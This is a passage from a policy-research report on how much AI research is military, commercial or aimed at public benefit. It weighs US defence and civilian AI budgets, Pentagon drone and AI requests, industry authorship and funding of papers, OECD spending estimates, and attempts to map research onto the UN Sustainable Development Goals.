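Conference papers may offer better data. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* requires authors whose papers are accepted to disclose all their sources of funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) used acknowledgements to identify company funding of AI conference papers, and the same method could identify funding from defence agencies.

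Even a complete record would show who paid for the research but not how it is used. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a study of American defence grant calls, concludes that academics and military agencies enlist each other, with academics gaining support for problems they already want to solve and agencies gaining influence over which problems academics choose.

### What secrecy hides

Secrecy lowers all of these indicators, but in different ways. Counts of employers and funders mostly miss research that is close to use. The Defense Department divides its research budget into eight categories and wants results from the first two, basic and applied research, to be as open as possible. It often classifies results from the later categories, which receive most of the money. In China, the army's Strategic Support Force and Equipment Development Department were two of the main drivers of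 military AI, but CSET found few public AI papers from either between 2010 and 2020. Their researchers may have published under other affiliations, or the work may be classified.

Patent counts miss inventions that governments order kept secret and inventions that companies never patent because they don't want to describe them in public. Garcia and Katirai could label only documented ties, so because of secret contracts, their 44% understates the share of companies with ties. Counts of surveillance tasks miss classified papers and public papers whose authors describe a targeting problem as ordinary object detection.

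The true military share of AI research depends on how much military and civilian research goes unpublished. Suppose 50 of 1,000 published AI papers are military, or 5%. If armed forces had done another 100 papers' worth of research in secret, the true share would be 150 out of 1,100, or about 14%. If companies had also withheld 1,000 papers' worth of civilian research, it would be about 7%. If they had withheld 2,000 instead, it would be just under 5%, slightly below the published figure.

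## What do government budgets show about defence and civilian AI research?

Public budgets record some military research that is never published in a journal, because a legislature has to approve the money even when the results stay secret. In the United States, defence agencies accounted for 23% to 37% of federal AI research in the 2026 budget request, depending on which programmes count as AI. Including purchases of drones and other autonomous systems raises the defence share to about 86%. The published figures for China and the European Union are too incomplete to give a comparable share.

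### Searching grant descriptions for AI

The OECD's *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* describes a trial of Fundstat, a tool the OECD built to find AI projects by searching project descriptions. The trial covered 13 funding databases from eight countries and the EU.

The team began with two existing lists of AI terms. A program then searched AI journals and the funding databases for other words that writers use in similar ways. The team removed the most ambiguous words and divided the rest into core and non-core terms. Core terms, such as "machine learning", almost always refer to AI. Non-core terms also have a meaning outside AI, as "neural network" does in brain research. A project counts as AI-related if its abstract contains at least one core term or two non-core terms.

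By this method, AI funding in the 13 databases grew from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. The OECD warns that this seventeen-fold rise slightly overstates the growth, because some databases lack data for the early years. Among the funders with complete data from 2008 to 2018, the total rose about fourfold, from $525 million to $2.2 billion. Some of that rise may also reflect changes in how applicants describe their work, since they have more reason to write "machine learning" in an abstract once funders are looking for it.

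The 13 databases cover research councils, medical and science funders, innovation programmes and the EU's research programmes, but no defence agencies. Fundstat therefore can't show what share of public AI funding goes to defence. Treating its $3.6 billion as the total for all public AI research would wrongly suggest that governments pay for almost no military AI.

American budget figures give some idea of how much federal AI funding is missing from Fundstat. The only American funders it includes are the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supplied more than three-quarters of all the AI funding it records. In 2024 these two agencies accounted for about 54% of federal AI research under a broad count, defence agencies for about 21%, and the Department of Energy and other civilian agencies for the rest.

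Defence ministries could take part without sharing their files, because the OECD can send its search code to funders whose databases are confidential. The funder runs the search and returns only the totals.

### The American research budget

The most detailed American figures come from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research. Each agency reports its own spending. NITRD (2026) published the latest figures in May as a supplement to the president's budget for fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026.

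NITRD separates "core AI", meaning programmes mainly about AI, from "AI crosscut", meaning the AI part of programmes mainly about something else, such as cybersecurity or data management. The 2026 request for core AI was $1,834 million. The Defense Department requested $340 million of this. DARPA, its agency for high-risk research, reports separately and requested another $242 million. Together they made up 31.7% of the core AI request.

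The crosscut adds $989 million, but only $54 million of that is for defence, so including it lowers the defence share to 22.5%. The table shows the share under these two definitions and two others.

| What counts | 2024, final | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Core AI | 30.5% | 32.0% | 31.7% |
| Core AI, with the nuclear weapons agency as defence | 33.2% | 35.4% | 36.2% |
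| Core AI and AI crosscut | 20.6% | 20.4% | 22.5% |
| Core AI and all robotics and autonomous systems | 37.6% | 37.4% | 36.9% |

The share barely changes from year to year but varies greatly with the definition used. In the second row, only the classification of the National Nuclear Security Administration changes. This agency looks after American nuclear weapons but belongs to the Department of Energy. Its AI research counts as civilian when sorted by department, but most of it counts as defence when sorted by purpose.

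The defence share is lower in the crosscut mainly because of how agencies report their funding. NIH reported $576 million of the $989 million in the 2026 request. It counted 40% of its large programme on managing and analysing data as AI, while the Defense Department counted 11% of its own. The gap is wider for robotics and autonomous systems, where NSF counted half of its funding as AI and the Defense Department about 1%. DARPA reported no crosscut.

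Military robots may use less AI than the robots in NSF's projects, but a gap between 50% and 1% looks more like a difference in how the agencies count. If the Defense Department had counted half of its robotics funding as AI, its share of the broad total in 2026 would have been 25.1% instead of 22.5%. The fourth row of the table avoids this problem by including every agency's robotics funding in full, but that brings in some robotics that has little to do with AI.

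NITRD's figures probably also leave out much military development work. Under the broad count, they put defence AI research at $806 million in 2024. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* reports that the Defense Department requested $1.8 billion that year for AI research, development, testing and evaluation. Using that figure instead would raise the 2024 defence share from 20.6% to about 37%. The $1.8 billion is a request, while NITRD's figures are final budgets, but Congress would have had to cut the request by more than half to explain the difference.

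### Purchases in the Pentagon's AI figures

News reports usually give far larger sums than these. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, which CDO Magazine (2025) described as a record investment in AI and autonomy with its own budget line. Most of the money was for vehicles. Breaking Defense (2025) listed $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground vehicles. Another $1.2 billion was for "enabling capabilities" such as autonomy software.

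The "dedicated line" was a total that officials had added up from many places. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, searched the budget documents for words such as "autonomous" and found them in the papers for 348 lines, 62 of them for procurement (buying finished equipment). A count of lines doesn't show how the money is divided, because one line for buying aircraft can be larger than dozens of research lines.

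Civilian agencies requested $2.2 billion for AI research in the same year as the Pentagon's $13.4 billion, which puts the defence share at 86%. This is a poor measure of research. The Pentagon's figure includes finished drones and the civilian figure includes no such purchases, so the 86% mostly reflects the higher cost of drones compared with grants.

The request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, is larger and harder to interpret. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* lists $58.5 billion for AI. Most of that appears to come from a separate request for one-time money, which the department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks down by budget category. That request also includes a drone programme called Drone Dominance.

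| Item | Request | Budget category |
|---|---:|---|
| AI infrastructure, such as computing centres | $46.0 billion | $33.7 billion procurement, $12.3 billion operations |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details secret) | $2.4 billion | Research and development |
| Projects to speed up the use of AI | $0.5 billion | Research and development |
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Research and development |

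The largest AI item contains no money labelled as research. Researchers may well use the computing centres, but intelligence analysts and supply officers may too, and the budget does not show each group's share. The $58.5 billion also includes Maven Smart System, which helps commanders make decisions, and a platform that gives the department's staff access to commercial AI models.

All of the drone programme's money is labelled as research, but most of it would pay for other things. The programme would spend $16.9 billion on buying drones and other unmanned systems and supporting the factories that make them, $14.4 billion on defences against enemy drones, $13.5 billion on a supply network with leased sites and thousands of containers, and $4.3 billion on staff, training and exercises. Only the remaining $4.5 billion, for software and controls that let autonomous systems work together, clearly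 resembles AI research.

Adding that $4.5 billion to the two smaller AI items gives $7.4 billion, or 7% of the $102.5 billion in the table. This is still more than three times what civilian agencies requested for AI research in 2026. However, much of it would fund prototypes and systems integration, and NITRD's civilian figures include little work at that late stage. NITRD's totals are the better guide to who funds AI research, while the $7.4 billion is a rough indication of how much military development they may leave out.

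Even the total for drones is uncertain. Slides for the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) add $20.6 billion for "other autonomous and remotely operated systems" to the $53.6 billion, for a total of more than $74 billion. But the department's overview book lists $20.6 billion for defences against drones, and MeriTalk reported that this includes the $14.4 billion already in Drone Dominance. If both documents refer to the same $20.6 billion, the $74 billion counts $14.4 billion twice and the true total is about $60 billion.

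### What Congress did with the requests

A budget request is what the president proposes to spend. Congress then grants budget authority, which is permission to commit money, and agencies may spend the money over several years. NITRD's "final" figures for 2024 are budget authority, so they don't show exactly what agencies spent.

For 2026 the president proposed deep cuts to civilian science, which would have reduced NITRD's broad AI total by a third, from $4.2 billion to $2.8 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* found that Congress gave all five agencies it covers more than the president had requested, and gave military research roughly what he requested. The civilian AI figures for 2026 are therefore probably too low. If Congress kept civilian AI research at its 2025 level and gave defence exactly its request, the defence share under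 the broad count would be 16%, not 22.5%.

The defence figure for 2026 may be too low as well. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the president's proposal would raise the Defense Department's research funding by 23%, but only with $37.1 billion of one-time money. Without that money, funding would fall by 18%. In NITRD's figures, defence AI research falls by 26%, which suggests that the figures leave out the one-time money.

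The gap between request and outcome is far larger for the drone programme. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the group that runs it, up from $225.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Nearly all of this depended on a $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026) reported that by August no spending bill in Congress had accounted for the package. Three weeks before the fiscal year began, the package still had not advanced, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

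The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $1 billion for the drone group, less than 2% of the request. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into the regular budget, with drones among their priorities. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress depends on steady yearly funding, not single infusions of cash. In November 2026 the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (2026). An analyst who measured military AI by the April request would have included tens of billions of dollars that the Pentagon may never receive.

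### Europe and China

Nobody can calculate a similar share for the European Union, because it has no consistent method for tagging AI spending. In *From Frameworks to Factories*, a study for the think tank Open Future, Warso and Keseru (2026) tried to trace how the EU and private investors fund AI. In Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, AI is a priority across many parts of the budget but has no line of its own. Elsewhere, wider budgets for digital technology include AI spending without listing it separately.

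The available detail also depends on who manages the money. The European Commission runs some programmes directly, shares others with member states, and leaves others to bodies such as the European Investment Bank, and each arrangement has its own disclosure rules. Projects once labelled "computer vision" or "machine learning" now often carry a general "AI" tag, so a count of AI-tagged projects could rise even if the research stayed the same. Warso and Keseru found even less information on AI investment in defence and security than on other AI investment, and their study doesn't cover what member states spend from their own budgets.

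Europe's headline figures are mostly targets. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €150 billion pledged by investors and companies. This equals the total of the EU's 2018 goal, which was €20 billion a year for a decade, although Warso and Keseru treat the earlier goal as €20 billion in all and call the new one a tenfold increase. Both targets combine public and private money, and neither separates research from data centres or commercial investment. The Commission's plan to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI between 2021 and 2027, through the Horizon Europe and Digital Europe programmes, gives a firmer figure for public funding.

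The best-known estimate for China is now old. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of CSET used published budgets and assumptions about how much of each went to AI to estimate that the government spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI R&D in 2018. They had only low to moderate confidence in this range, but were more confident that China was not spending the tens of billions a year that some people had suggested.

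The estimates for China range from $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion for defence and from $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion for civilian research. Pairing the lowest defence figure with the highest civilian one gives a defence share of 5%, and the reverse gives 61%. The estimates are useful for judging the rough size of China's spending, but they are far too imprecise to show how it divides between defence and civilian research.

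In a later study of Chinese military procurement, CSET estimated that the army spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems. That figure covers purchases, so it can't be used to update the research estimate.

### Is basic research military when an army pays for it?

Some of the money in the American defence figures goes to university scientists who are not trying to develop weapons. David Widder, Sireesh Gururaja and Lucy Suchman argue in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* that this research still serves military aims. Their evidence comes from grant solicitations, in which an agency describes the research it hopes to fund.

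They downloaded 46,175 solicitations from the US government's grants website, dating from late 2007 to late 2023. They kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department, then narrowed these to 7,187 PDF files. The other file types were mostly budgets, templates and instructions, though a few Word documents contained details of grants. The remaining documents covered every field of research, so the team used a search engine to find calls about AI. They also used one program to group calls that agencies reissue each year and another to sort passages into 40 topics. Then they read selected calls closely. They did not aim to measure how common military language is, and they report no percentage.

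One main example is the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship. It invites "blue sky" research and defines basic research as study without specific applications in mind, but requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. It also aims to train students for the defence workforce. Another call for basic research, from the Army Research Office, suggests that work on laser sensing could help aim artillery. A third offers money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things".

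Widder and colleagues conclude from such calls that the label "basic" lets researchers avoid moral questions about their funding. A scientist can think of a project as pure mathematics or computer science while writing a proposal that explains its value in war, because reviewers will rank it partly on that value. Universities can also use such labels broadly. At Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, a debate over the ethics of military funding centred on the difference between weapons research and other research. An autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher counted as other research because the university had not mounted any weapons on it.

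The opposing argument is that these grants pay for general science that anyone can use. A better method for training neural networks, for example, will help a hospital as much as a missile maker. The department's Basic Research Office cites Vannevar Bush, the engineer who made the classic argument for public science in 1945, for the idea that practical applications come from basic research. If the results are public, nobody can reserve them for armies, and Carnegie Mellon requires by default that researchers be free to publish military-funded work.

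Solicitations are also weak evidence of the research that scientists later do. An applicant seeking money for a theory of learning has an incentive to add a paragraph about battlefield uses and then carry out the same project that NSF would have funded. Widder and colleagues accept that studying the contracts that agencies awarded would deepen their work.

The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would move $1.5 billion away from "underperforming and non-defense-specific research", and its overview book shows basic research falling from $2.7 billion in 2025 to $2.1 billion. This supports the view that defence money has paid for general science, and suggests that such funding lasts only while the department sees some military benefit in it.

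Both sides can be right because they define purpose differently. The grants are military if purpose means what the funder wants, which is the standard the OECD also prefers, and the funding calls are good evidence of that. An analyst who sorted the resulting papers by topic would classify many of them as civilian.

Basic research made up about 9% of the Pentagon's 2026 science and technology budget, which also covers applied research and early technology development. If the Pentagon's AI research had the same mix, counting the basic part as civilian would lower the defence share of core AI only slightly, from 31.7% to 29%. Applied research is a larger category, and how to classify it is less clear because some calls for proposals invite basic and applied work together. Counting both as civilian would lower the share to 20%.

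## How much AI research is commercial?

No study directly measures how much AI research has a commercial purpose, so analysts look at whether a paper's authors work for a company, whether a company funded it, or the work's stated purpose. The first two measures are imperfect because companies can also fund or staff research with no product in view. In one section of arXiv, about 36% of the papers from 2025 had a company author, while in a broader count, industry produced 11.5% of computer science publications on AI. About 10% of papers at leading conferences acknowledge company funding. The company share is larger when measured by spending, since companies pay for most AI research in the United States and the European Union.

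### Papers with company authors

Stanford HAI, which counts only computer science, put industry's share of AI publications at 11.5% in 2024. Universities produced 68.1%, government institutions 12.4% and non-profit organisations 4.6%. In the United States, industry's share was about a quarter. These figures exclude publications with unknown affiliations. The sector shares add up to 100%, so a paper by a company and a university can't count in full towards both. The share of papers with any company author is therefore probably higher than 11.5%.

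The share is much higher on arXiv. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected the papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category from 2021 to 2025 and had GPT-4o-mini sort them by their authors' affiliations. The model was right about 93 of 100 papers that people checked. It left more than a third of the 2025 papers unclassified, so the researchers read 50 of those. Of these, 62% had only academic authors, 30% had both academic and company authors, and the remaining 8% had only company authors. The last column below applies those proportions to all the unclassified papers.

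| Authors, 2025 | Papers | Share | Share with unplaced papers reassigned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Academic only | 18,335 | 41% | 64% |
| Academic and company | 7,441 | 17% | 28% |
| Company only | 2,594 | 6% | 9% |
| Unplaced | 16,462 | 37% | |

About 36% of the papers therefore had a company author, give or take five percentage points because the hand-checked sample was small. The same calculation gives about 35% for 2021, so the share hardly changed even though the number of papers more than tripled.

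One drawback of counting every paper with at least one company author is that the share rises as teams grow. If a fraction *c* of authors work for companies, the rest work for universities, and teams form at random, the chance that a team of *k* people includes both is 1 − *c*^*k* − (1 − *c*)^*k*. If a fifth of authors work for companies, this chance is 32% for teams of two and 74% for teams of six. Maganur and Kejriwal allowed for this by dividing the observed share of mixed papers by the share that random teams of the same sizes would produce. The result was well below 1 in every major subfield, so company and university researchers write together less often than they would if teams formed at random.

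Companies' share is higher still among the most prominent work. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, *Science*, 2023) found that papers with an industry co-author rose from 22% of those at leading conferences in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford HAI's latest figures cover a wider group of "notable" models, which Epoch AI selects for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citations. Companies alone made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6%), and universities alone made one.

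Part of that dominance comes from how models are classified. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), Epoch AI calls a model a collaboration only if industry and academia each supply at least 30% of its authors. A model with eight company authors and two university authors therefore counts as industry only, while Maganur and Kejriwal would call the same team mixed. But only five of the 95 models were collaborations, so even under a looser rule, companies would still be involved in nearly all of them.

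Citation data suggest the opposite. The number of top-100 papers that industry produced alone was already down sharply in 2023, and it fell to six in 2024. Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so at least one must have had co-authors from outside industry. Counting only papers that companies wrote alone therefore understates their part in influential research.

### Papers that companies paid for

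Companies can also fund university teams. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* looked for such funding in 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. The funders' names came from Scopus, a commercial database of publications that extracts them mainly from acknowledgements.

The wider citation network around those papers contained 78,333 funder names. One person looked up the 4,206 names that appeared at least ten times and marked a funder as a company if it was neither public nor non-profit. These names made up only 5% of the list but 74% of all funder mentions. Software then searched the rarer names for close matches to the companies already found.

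Company-funded papers rose from 0.6% of the total in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Over the last five years of the study, an average of 10% of papers had company funding, 51% acknowledged only public or non-profit funders, and 39% named no funder. The study's title refers to "Big Tech", but these figures count funding from any company, so the share funded by the largest technology firms must be below 10%.

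The biggest gap is probably companies' own research. An engineer on Google's payroll usually has no grant to acknowledge, so a paper written entirely inside Google may count as unfunded. At the two machine-learning conferences in the study, 53% of papers named no funder, and these likely include many of the papers from company laboratories. Acknowledgements also tend to omit support such as free computing time or access to a model. The study also leaves out NeurIPS, because the team could not match it in Scopus.

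The 10% is therefore best read as a minimum for company-funded outside research. It can't be added to a count of papers with company authors, because a paper can have both a company author and a company grant.

Company-funded papers have disproportionate influence. They averaged 304 citations, compared with 171 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 49 for papers with none. They made up just under 10% of the papers but, by those averages, received about 22% of the citations.

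One of the study's headline comparisons exaggerates this lead. It counts 12% of company-funded papers as highly cited, against 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding. The threshold for "highly cited" was each group's h-index, the largest number *h* for which *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. This was 570 for company-funded papers and 893 for the other, much larger group, so company-funded papers needed fewer citations to qualify. The medians are a fairer comparison, at 86 citations for company-funded papers and 44 for the others.

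### What researchers say their work is for

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tried to infer the purpose of research from the papers themselves. They labelled the values used to justify the work in 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. The values were mostly technical, such as performance, generalisation, efficiency and novelty. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project connected to a need in society, and 1% discussed how it might do harm.

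The remaining 85% should not be counted as commercial. A paper that presents a faster way to train a network and doesn't mention society might help a bank, a hospital or no one. The result shows that authors seldom state a social aim, so sorting papers by stated aim leaves most of them unclassified. The sample also consists of highly cited papers, so it better represents the work that other researchers build on than the field's whole output.

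Both figures are also old, since the newest papers in the sample date from 2019. In 2020 NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, which would have made mentions of harm more common even if the research had stayed the same. Someone would need to repeat the coding on recent papers before using either figure to describe AI research today. A language model could now code thousands of papers, but it would have to tell a real justification from a passing mention, and Silva and Oduro's two models agreed least on that kind of judgement.

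### Why these measures disagree

Four imaginary papers show how the measures come apart.

| Paper | Company author | Company funder named | Social need explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company laboratory studies why large networks learn | Yes | No | No |
| A university team with a public grant predicts which adverts people will click | No | No | No |
| A university team plans delivery routes with a retailer's money | No | Yes | No |
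| A company that makes scanners detects tumours | Yes | No | Yes |

The advert paper has the most obvious commercial use, but an analyst who classified papers by their authors and funders would miss it. The study of why networks learn is basic science, but a count of papers with company authors would include it. The tumour detector could earn its maker a lot of money and also save lives, so it fits under both commerce and public benefit.

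Real companies show the same mixture. ETO lists United Imaging Healthcare, a medical imaging company, among the companies that publish most on AI and medicine, and the carmakers BMW and Honda among those that publish most on autonomous systems. Meta created PyTorch, a machine-learning library that many researchers now use. The paper that introduced it has company authors, but many people who benefit from the software have no connection to Meta's business.

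Company authorship of a paper is good evidence that the company saw some advantage in the work. That advantage may be a product, a reputation that attracts good researchers, or early knowledge of ideas that could matter in ten years. The share of papers with company authors therefore measures how much AI research companies take part in. It both overcounts and undercounts research aimed at a product, and nobody has measured by how much.

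### Counting money instead of papers

Public AI research budgets are small compared with private investment in AI. By NITRD's broad count, the American government's AI research budget, including defence, was about $3.9 billion in 2024. Quartz, reporting on the 2026 AI Index, put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, roughly 70 times as much.

That ratio is not a reliable guide to research spending, because investors' money also pays for data centres, sales staff and the cost of serving customers, while NITRD counts only research. Investment in AI firms also leaves out what established companies such as Google spend from their own revenue. A fair comparison needs figures for company spending on AI research and development, which most companies don't publish. Many report only a total for all R&D.

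The OECD and the European Commission therefore estimated it from the top down. Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, started with each country's total investment in R&D, taken from its national accounts, and multiplied it by an "AI intensity coefficient", meaning the fraction they assumed to be AI. For R&D, the coefficient is the average of two shares:

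AI R&D = total R&D × (AI share of patents + AI share of publications) / 2

In Germany, AI made up 2.5% of patents and 15.1% of publications, which average 8.8%. Applied to roughly €123 billion of R&D, that gives €10.8 billion for AI. The results for 2023 were:

| | AI R&D | Private share |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | €89.8 billion | 74% |
| European Union | €33.4 billion | 84% |
| Japan | €10.5 billion | 89% |
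| United Kingdom | €5.0 billion | 57% |
| Canada | €2.6 billion | 54% |

In the United States, industry accounts for about a quarter of AI publications but about three-quarters of estimated AI research spending. If both figures are right, American companies spend nearly nine times as much per publication as everyone else, partly because they run expensive experiments and partly because they never publish some of their work.

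The table covers only research. The same project also produced a larger figure that appears more often: €257 billion of AI investment in the EU, 73% of it private. R&D is 13% of that total, according to the OECD's *What gets measured gets managed*. Most of the rest is software, equipment and pay for computing specialists, so the 73% doesn't measure industry's share of AI research.

### What the estimates can't show

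The private shares in the table contain no information about AI, because Fonteneau and colleagues apply one coefficient per country to both public and private R&D. If 8.8% of German companies' research is AI, they assume that 8.8% of German universities' research is too. Dividing private AI research by total AI research cancels the coefficient and leaves the private share of R&D in all fields.

Even so, companies in the United States very probably spend more on AI research than the public sector does. Public spending would match theirs only if AI's share of public research were nearly three times its share of company research, which is hard to believe when companies make almost all the notable models. In the EU, AI's share of public research would have to be more than five times as large. The conclusion is less certain for Britain and Canada, where a share only 1.2 or 1.3 times as large would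 be enough.

The line between public and private is also rough. Fonteneau and colleagues define the public sector as three branches of the economy: public administration and defence, education, and health and social work. Everything else counts as private. A private university therefore counts as public, while a state-funded institute may count as private if statisticians classify it under scientific research, a separate branch.

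The amounts are less certain than the shares. The coefficient averages figures for patents and publications, which measure very different things. Germany's AI research would come to about €3 billion using patents alone and more than €18 billion using publications alone. The publication share also varies by source. It averages 14% across EU countries in the OECD's data, whereas ETO puts AI at 6% of articles worldwide. Using 6% for Germany would halve the estimate to about €5 billion.

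Fonteneau and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were, but they barely tested the R&D estimate. In one test, they changed the coefficients for skills, equipment and several other categories, but not the one for R&D. In another, they multiplied each coefficient by one plus or minus its standard deviation across countries. This moves large coefficients a lot and small ones very little, whatever the real uncertainty. A standard deviation of 0.03, for example, moves an estimate by 3%, even if the coefficient could easily be wrong by half. The narrow range they report for R&D is a result of this arithmetic and doesn't show that the estimate is precise.

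Comparing these amounts with budgets suggests that they are too high. By this method, the public part of American AI research was about €23 billion ($25 billion) in 2023, more than six times NITRD's count of federal AI research for 2024. Part of the gap arises because universities and hospitals also spend money from states, charities and their own income, and because NITRD probably misses much military development, but these reasons seem unlikely to explain all of it. If the method overstates private research to the same degree, American companies spent about $11 billion on AI research in 2023, still nearly three times the federal figure.

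The method can also credit research to a country where it wasn't done. It assigns Ireland €4.3 billion of AI research in 2023, more than France's €3.9 billion, although France has over ten times as many people. National accounts record R&D as an asset of the company that owns it, and many multinational companies hold their intellectual property in Ireland, though the researchers who created it may work in California.

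Earlier estimates were also far lower. The European Commission's AI Watch project put all AI investment in the EU, not just research, at between €12.7 billion and €16 billion in 2020. Fonteneau and colleagues' figures imply almost €30 billion for research alone in 2019. The two projects define AI and investment differently, so their figures can't be combined to show a trend.

Fonteneau and colleagues call their results broad estimates and say that patents may not track spending one for one. Their method is most useful for ranking large economies and for judging whether a country's AI research costs millions or billions. It can't separate work on an advertising system from work on a cancer detector, or show how leading AI companies divide their effort, because it classifies patents and publications only as AI or not AI. The framework also assumes, but does not test, that public money mainly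 supports foundational research while private money concentrates on development and commercial use.

Better figures are some years away. In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted new rules for national accounts that list AI as a type of software asset for the first time, and Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates by 2029 or 2030. The OECD says there is still no standard definition of AI investment as a separate asset. The new accounts should improve estimates of how much companies and governments invest in AI systems, but they will value those systems largely by what they cost to make, regardless of their use.

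## How much AI research aims at health, poverty relief or the environment?

A company's research can also serve the public, as the imaginary tumour detector does, so subtracting commercial and military research from the total doesn't give the public-benefit share. Analysts have to count public-benefit research directly, and they haven't agreed on a figure for AI as a whole. About 4% of robotics papers give sustainability as a motive. Roughly 10% of English-language AI articles concern medicine. In some branches of engineering, up to 30% of AI articles discuss sustainable development. These figures differ because they cover different fields, and also because analysts counted different kinds of link between a paper and the public good.

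### Sorting research by the UN's goals

Most studies define public benefit by the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which all UN members adopted in 2015 and hope to reach by 2030. The 17 goals include ending poverty and hunger, improving health and education, and acting on climate change. They also include economic growth and "industry, innovation and infrastructure", so a paper on faster factory robots can match a goal even if only the factory's owner benefits. The share of research relevant to the SDGs is therefore larger than the share that concerns health, poverty, education or the environment.

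Governments wrote the UN Sustainable Development Goals as policy aims, and the goals don't correspond neatly to research topics. *Consensus and dissensus in 'mappings' of science for Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs)*, a post on the Leiden University blog Leiden Madtrics, gives this as a reason why attempts to match papers to the goals disagree.

Analysts usually match papers to the UN Sustainable Development Goals with keyword queries or trained models. Anyone can read a query and see why it selected a paper, but queries tend to miss many relevant papers, as keyword lists for AI research do. The Aurora network of European universities consulted 244 senior researchers about its queries, and the final version still averaged only 70% precision and 14% recall, according to *AI for mapping multi-lingual research papers*. With those averages, a query returns about a fifth as many papers as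 belong to the goal (0.14/0.70).

The results matter to universities because Times Higher Education uses a method of this kind in its rankings of their social impact, as *Evaluating approaches to identifying research supporting the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals* (2022) describes.

### Two searches for the same goals

In *Mapping scholarly publications related to the Sustainable Development Goals* (2020), Armitage, Lorenz and Mikki of the University of Bergen's library tested whether independent queries find the same papers. They wrote their own queries for six goals (poverty, hunger, health, energy, climate and oceans) and compared them with the publisher Elsevier's, running both sets on Web of Science for papers from 2015 to 2018.

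The Bergen queries came from the detailed targets under each goal. Most targets describe an action as well as a topic, so many of the queries required both. For example, a paper matched the target on child deaths only if it mentioned reducing them.

For every goal, fewer than 25% of the papers that at least one approach found appeared in the results of both. If the two approaches found the same number of papers, a 25% overlap would mean that each found only 40% of the papers the other found.

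The team then removed most of the action words and loosened some other conditions. The overlap for health rose to 56%, the highest for any goal, but almost a million health papers still appeared in only one of the two sets, while 1.2 million appeared in both. For poverty, the overlap became even smaller, because the looser Bergen query found many more papers while Elsevier's set stayed small.

The gap seems to come from different definitions of relevant research, not from careless searching by the Bergen team. The three Bergen authors read 30 random papers for each goal from their stricter queries and judged between 80% (hunger) and 97% (health) to be clearly relevant by their own definition. A paper could match Elsevier's climate query just by containing the phrase "climate change", while the Bergen queries also required a term such as "adaptation" or "mitigation". Bergen's ocean query was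 meant to find work on managing a marine reserve but not basic research on marine biodiversity, which helps conservation only indirectly.

Some differences were unintended results of how the queries were worded. Elsevier's poverty query listed phrases such as "poverty reduction", so it would miss a paper on "ending poverty". Bergen's poverty query picked up some cancer studies because they used "economic" and "control" in unrelated sentences.

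The choice of query also changed which countries seemed to contribute most. Nine of the top ten countries for ocean research changed position. Among least developed countries, the ten that published most on energy supplied 1% of the energy papers by Bergen's strict count and 0.4% by Elsevier's.

Elsevier's queries date from 2019, but newer tools still disagree. Jacouton, Maroni and Marelli (2026) compared how two programs detect the goals in European policy documents and World Bank project documents. The programs largely agreed on health, economic growth and climate, but differed widely on poverty. Estimates of how much research concerns health therefore deserve more trust than estimates for poverty.

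### A model trained on researchers' own answers

Queries find only the links that a text mentions. A paper on semiconductor physics may never mention solar panels, even though they depend on that physics. To include such links, the OECD working paper *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues, 2025) uses a model trained on researchers' judgements of their own work.

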